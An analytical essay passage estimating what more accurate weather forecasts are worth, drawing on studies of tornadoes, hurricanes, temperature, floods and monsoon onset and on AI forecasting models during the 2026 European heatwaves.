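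Simmons also worried that long warnings might tempt people to drive away. Of 23 people killed in one outbreak in Oklahoma and Missouri, eight were in cars. But the two economists had no data on how the people in their sample died, so they could not test this.

The summary of their later book, the American Meteorological Society's *Economic and Societal Impacts of Tornadoes*, makes the more cautious claim that warning time beyond 15 minutes does not reduce casualties further. This is plausible for families with basements, who are as safe with five minutes' warning as with thirty. Nursing homes and families in trailers might well benefit from the extra time, but that benefit would barely affect an average over all households.

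False alarms matter about as much as warning time. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compares areas by the share of past warnings that were false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and injuries by 14 to 32%. Forecasters might gain a few minutes by issuing warnings on weaker evidence, but the extra false alarms could cancel the benefit.

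Warnings also have to reach people. According to Ashley, Simmons and Sutter estimated that expected deaths were 64% lower for tornadoes during the day than at night. Some of that difference is probably due to people sleeping through warnings, which a longer lead time would not prevent.

### Hurricanes

Molina and Rudik examined all 31 hurricanes that struck the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. For each county and storm, they reconstructed the official wind forecast and its uncertainty from 1,000 simulated tracks and wind speeds. They then averaged the forecasts made one, two and three days before landfall.

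One test of whether anyone acted on the forecasts is federal spending on emergency protection, such as evacuations and temporary levees. This spending barely changed with the forecast until the predicted wind passed 20 metres per second. Counties forecast to have winds of 20–25 m/s received $4 million more than counties forecast to have almost no wind, and those with a forecast above 30 m/s received $36 million more.

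Next they compared counties with the same actual wind and rain but different forecast errors. Where the forecast wind was 4–6 m/s too low, damage was $47 million higher. Where it was 8–10 m/s too low, which happened in 1.7% of cases, damage was more than $220 million higher and federal recovery costs rose by another $20 million. The most likely explanation is that people had prepared too little.

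To value an improvement, Molina and Rudik extended the cost-loss model to protection that people can increase by degrees. Let σ be the standard deviation of the forecast error, and let each unit of squared error add β to the cost of damage and recovery. The expected cost of errors is then βσ², and reducing σ slightly saves

2 × σ × β

per m/s. The formula leaves out the cost of protection because people who already choose the best level of protection gain as much as they pay when they adjust it slightly. In counties with hurricane-force winds, β was about $5.5 million. At the average σ of 1.4 m/s, the saving comes to about $15 million per m/s for each county and storm. In counties with weaker winds, better forecasts had no measurable value.

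Until 2007, errors in forecasts of hurricane wind speed fell by 0.4% a year. That year the US government started a programme to improve hurricane forecasts, and errors have since fallen by about 3% a year. Molina and Rudik estimate that the faster progress cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19%, or $2 billion per storm. The programme spent about $250 million on research and operations from 2009 to 2019.

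The dollar figure is much less certain than the comparison with the budget suggests. An earlier version of Molina and Rudik's paper also gave 19%, but put the saving at $5 billion per hurricane. That version covered only 18 particularly strong or costly storms, according to NBER's *The Value of Improving Hurricane Forecasts*, while the newer one includes weaker storms. Surveys have given far lower values, with households in at-risk areas valuing recent improvements at about $300 million a year, roughly a tenth of what $2 billion per storm implies.

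Several gaps in the data could bias the estimate in either direction. The federal records don't show when a county asked for money, so some of the "protective" spending may have come after landfall. Damage records are incomplete, and the main estimate covers only wind forecasts, although flooding causes more than half of hurricane damage. When forecasts were too high, damage was slightly lower, but the data leave out some of the cost of the unnecessary preparations.

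The study also measures the value of accuracy at a fixed range of lead times. Because it averages three days of forecasts, it can't show whether accuracy three days ahead is worth more than accuracy one day ahead. Molina and Rudik leave this question for future research.

### Heat and cold

*Fatal Errors* (Shrader, Bakkensen and Lemoine, 2023) makes a similar comparison for everyday temperature forecasts. It combines every recorded death in the continental United States from 2005 to 2017 with the National Weather Service's next-day temperature forecasts. It then compares days with the same actual temperature to see whether more people died when the forecast was wrong.

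On days forecast to average above 30 °C, each degree by which the forecast was too cool added 0.073 deaths per 100,000 people over six days, or about 3% of an average day's deaths. Forecasts that were too hot had almost no effect. In freezing weather the pattern reversed, and forecasts that were too warm increased deaths.

Forecasts that are too hot save hardly anyone, so they don't offset the deaths caused by forecasts that are too cool. Reducing both kinds of error would therefore save lives, and Shrader and colleagues estimate that halving the typical error would save about 2,200 a year.

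Most of these lives would be saved in ordinary weather. Days averaging 15–30 °C account for about 1,300 of them. Hot days account for fewer than 50, because they are rare and forecasts for them are already good. The estimate for hot days is very uncertain.

People seem to change their plans in response to forecasts. When the forecast for a hot day was one degree higher, people spent 40 minutes less on leisure, and residential electricity use rose by 0.14%. At the US government's usual value for a life, 2,200 lives are worth $21 billion, but after accounting for the cost of acting on forecasts, Shrader and colleagues estimate that people would pay only $2.1 billion a year for the improvement.

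The estimate assumes that forecast errors are random after accounting for location, season and actual weather. Adding humidity, wind and air pollution to the calculation changed the results little. The estimate also assumes that people would respond to better forecasts as they do to today's. If they came to trust the forecasts more, the benefit could be larger. Forecasts made up to six days ahead also affected mortality, although each additional day of notice added less to the effect.

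### Floods

River floods often give more notice than storms because rain takes time to travel downstream. Pappenberger, Cloke and colleagues (2015), in *The monetary benefit of early flood warnings in Europe*, estimated the benefit of the European Flood Awareness System (EFAS), which forecasts river flow up to ten days ahead. They reran its forecasts for 2012 and 2013 in 786 river catchments and counted hits, misses and false alarms. They then used flood damage records to calculate how much damage the warnings could have prevented, and estimated a benefit of about €400 for every euro invested.

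Those savings are estimates of damage that authorities could have avoided, rather than observed reductions. The calculation initially assumes that nobody else would have given the warning, although many countries have their own flood forecasts. The researchers also tested how much the result changed under different assumptions. A report from the European regional programme Interreg Danube quotes a return of €159 from the same study, so the 400 is best treated as approximate.

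The return also depends on how often floods happen. Pappenberger and colleagues cite studies of single floods in which forecasting returned 500 times its cost in Bangladesh and 176 times its cost in Thailand. In Sri Lanka, where floods were less frequent, it returned only 0.93 times its cost.

EFAS gives up some lead time to avoid false alarms. It issues a formal alert only if three ECMWF ensemble forecasts in a row give more than a 30% chance of a flood of a size expected once in five years. At least one non-ensemble forecast must agree, and the flood must be more than 48 hours away. With two forecasts a day, the third arrives a day after the first, so the first sign must come more than three days before the flood.

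Under such a rule, a small improvement that raised one probability from 28% to 31% could trigger the alert 12 hours earlier. Forecasts that fluctuate less could have the same effect without being more accurate on average. But if all the probabilities were near 10% or 60%, the improvement would not change the time of the alert.

### The claim that 24 hours cuts damage by 30%

Governments and aid agencies often say that a day's warning of a hazard cuts damage by 30%. The Global Commission on Adaptation helped spread this figure in its 2019 report *Adapt Now*, which applied it to both storms and heatwaves.

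The studies of hurricanes and floods don't confirm the claim about the value of a day's warning. Molina and Rudik compared more accurate forecasts with less accurate ones, and people had days of notice in both cases. Pappenberger and colleagues calculated avoided damage instead of observing it. To test the claim, researchers would need to compare similar places hit by similar events, some with a day's warning and some without.

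A single percentage for all hazards is also hard to believe. The share of damage that a warning prevents is roughly

share that action could prevent × share of people who get the warning × share who act

Suppose residents could save half the value of a flooded house and its contents by moving things upstairs. If 80% of them receive the warning and 75% of those act, the saving is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 30%. If only 30% of those warned act, the saving is 12%. Residents can prevent much less damage from a wind that takes the roof off, and heatwaves mainly harm people instead of property. So a 30% saving is possible for some floods but has no good support as a general rule.

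### Monsoon rains

Farmers choose crops and buy seed weeks before they know when the rains will come. Fiona Burlig and colleagues ran a randomised trial in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana to test whether a forecast would change those choices. Some villages received a long-range forecast of the start of the monsoon, others were offered insurance, and a third group got neither.

Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted less land, and those who got good news spent more on inputs. The forecast also changed which crops they chose, while insurance increased investment without changing crop choice. Because the researchers assigned villages at random, this is stronger evidence that people act on long-range forecasts than any comparison of past storms. But it shows the effect of having a forecast at all, and is little help in estimating the value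 of making an existing one 5% better.

AI models could make such forecasts available to many more farmers. Masiwal and colleagues define the start of the monsoon at each place as the first five-day wet spell typical of its rainy season. In their tests for 2019 to 2024, ECMWF's physics-based model and GenCast, an AI ensemble from Google DeepMind, predicted the start better than the average historical date did, up to about three weeks ahead. Because each place has only one monsoon onset a year, they also ran the openly available AI models on 1965 to 1978 to get more test cases. No model was best in every region and on every score, and most gave probabilities that were too high.

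These tests helped India's agriculture ministry choose two AI models for a 2025 service, which combined them and sent probability forecasts by text message to about 38 million farmers. That year the rains reached southern India very early and then stalled for almost three weeks. Both models' forecasts from 20 May had predicted the pause. The warning was useful because farmers further north who sowed in response to the early start could have lost their seed. But this was only one season, and the benchmark does not measure what farmers did with the messages.

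### Europe's heatwaves of 2026

Western Europe had its warmest summer on record in 2026. Officials counted over 4,700 excess deaths in the June heatwave across Spain, France, the Netherlands and Belgium (Cyprus Mail, *Western Europe records hottest June on record*, 2026). The Robert Koch Institute estimated about 5,120 heat deaths in Germany in the year up to 28 June (tünews, 2026).

ECMWF's forecasts gave some notice weeks in advance that the heat was coming. The table combines the accounts in Magnusson's *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026* (2026) and ECMWF's *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to August 2026* (2026).

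| Lead time | What the forecasts showed |
|---|---|
| Week 6 | A warm summer over most of Europe, but no individual heatwaves |
| Week 3 | Warmth over western Europe on average, and wrongly over Scandinavia; the May and June heatwaves were missing |
| 15 days | A weak warm signal for London on 26 May and for Angers, in western France, on 24 June |
| Week 2 | The timing of the May, June and July peaks in France, but not the August heatwave or the cool spell between May and June |
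| 5–8 days | A growing signal for London and Angers, stronger in the AI ensemble than in the physics-based one |
| Short range | The heat itself, with peaks too low in the physics-based model and closer to observations in the AI model |

Three weeks ahead, a hospital manager in France could have known the summer would probably be warm, but not that the last week of June would be dangerous. That would have been enough warning to check the air conditioning or avoid a staff shortage in July. A week ahead, the manager could have called in extra nurses for particular days.

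These examples make the forecasts look better than they would have seemed at the time. Magnusson picked London and Angers after the heatwaves had happened, so the comparison leaves out weak warm signals that were not followed by heatwaves. A manager who acted on every weak signal would have acted on those false alarms too. At the longest lead times, the forecasts became warmer as the summer went on, perhaps because the soil was getting drier, and gave little guidance on which weeks would be hottest.

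The stronger signal from the AI ensemble at 5–8 days would be valuable if it held up over many summers. Magnusson leaves open whether the AI model was better at predicting the weather pattern or only at representing extreme heat near the ground. The difference may not matter to a health service. But the death figures can't show how much the earlier signal helped, because nobody knows how many people would have died without it.

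### Do small gains at long range matter?

There is a reasonable case that making day-10 forecasts a few per cent better would change little. The argument is that few people act on a weak signal, and that warnings fail more often because of poor communication than poor accuracy.

The evidence for the first premise is fairly good. US protective spending barely responded to forecasts of moderate winds, and EFAS requires three forecasts above 30% before it issues an alert. But the Indian trial shows that people will act weeks ahead when they can't delay the decision. Users with low cost-loss ratios also have reason to act on weak signals, and early actions such as checking pumps or moving a delivery can cost little.

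With enough users, then, almost any change in a forecast will affect somebody's decision, but the benefit can still be tiny. Suppose a better model correctly gives a 21% chance of a flood where the old one gave 18%. Only users with cost-loss ratios between 0.18 and 0.21 act differently. If ratios are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that is 3% of users, and they save on average 1.5% of what they stand to lose. The whole group saves 0.045% of the amount at stake, or €450,000 per €1 billion.

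In general, the saving is half the square of the change in probability, so a change of 30 percentage points would save 100 times as much as a change of 3. The total saving is larger if most users have low ratios. If all ratios are between 0 and 0.2, a rise from 8% to 11% changes the decisions of 15% of users and saves five times as much. Small gains are therefore worth something when there are many users, but a few large changes in probability can easily be worth more than many small ones.

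Evidence from tornadoes supports the premise about communication, since extra minutes stop helping once people have had time to shelter. But accuracy and communication are hard to separate. People who have lived through many false alarms are more likely to die in the next tornado, and forecasters can reduce false alarms only by becoming more accurate or by missing more storms. Better communication also makes better forecasts more valuable, because an improvement in a warning helps twice as many people if twice as many act on it.

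The premise does support spending additional money where it helps most. Masiwal and colleagues note that next-day forecasts in some low-income countries have been worse than seven-day forecasts in rich ones. Closing that gap would add six days of lead time, while a good new model might add six hours.

AI models could make African rainfall forecasts both slightly more accurate and easier to access. In *Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts*, Nath, Sow and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble after statistically correcting all of them. The median improvement in CRPS was about 5%. The AI models did better in wet regions but worse in dry highlands, so switching would give some users less accurate forecasts. At longer lead times, the most skilful AI model was an ensemble trained on the CRPS.

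Nath and colleagues did not test whether the 5% would change any decisions. For many African weather services, it may matter more that they could run these models themselves, without a supercomputer. They would still need observations, which are sparse over much of the continent.

Small gains also add up. If errors in hurricane wind forecasts shrank by 3% a year instead of 0.4%, they would be a third smaller after 15 years than on the old trend. A county official would not have noticed any single year's improvement, but Molina and Rudik's 19% saving comes from the sum of them. This is the best argument for small gains, provided that each one is real and the next builds on it. The argument is weaker for single forecasts at day 10, which are so close to the limit of skill that less improvement is possible.

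### What 5% or six hours would be worth

The temperature and hurricane studies give enough detail to value a 5% reduction in forecast error. In both, the cost of errors depends on the squared error. Halving the error lowers the squared error by 75%, while a 5% reduction lowers it by 9.75%, or 13% as much.

For US temperature forecasts one day ahead, 13% of 2,200 lives is about 290 lives a year, with a statistical uncertainty range of roughly 130 to 450. Since 290 is only about one in 9,000 US deaths, no hospital or town could detect the improvement in its own records.

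For hurricanes, the same 5% saves about $1 million per storm in each county with hurricane-force winds, if the forecast has the average uncertainty of 1.4 m/s. Forecasts of strong winds are usually more uncertain. If the uncertainty were three times as large, the saving would be nine times as large, about $9 million. The benefit is concentrated in a few counties on a few days, whereas better temperature forecasts help a very small share of people almost everywhere.

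If temperature errors grow by 14% a day, as *WeatherBench*'s figures for days 3 to 5 imply, six hours of lead time correspond to 3.5% of the error and about 200 lives saved a year. A coastal community deciding whether to evacuate could gain more from six hours than this average suggests. Regnier found that waiting six hours longer can noticeably reduce false alarms. Those hours can also determine whether there is enough time to evacuate.

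Neither calculation applies directly to forecasts ten days ahead. Temperature forecasts affected deaths less with each extra day of notice, and a single day-10 forecast is barely more accurate than the long-term average. Cutting its error by 5% would therefore probably save far fewer than 290 lives, even though it could amount to more hours of lead time than the same cut at day 1.
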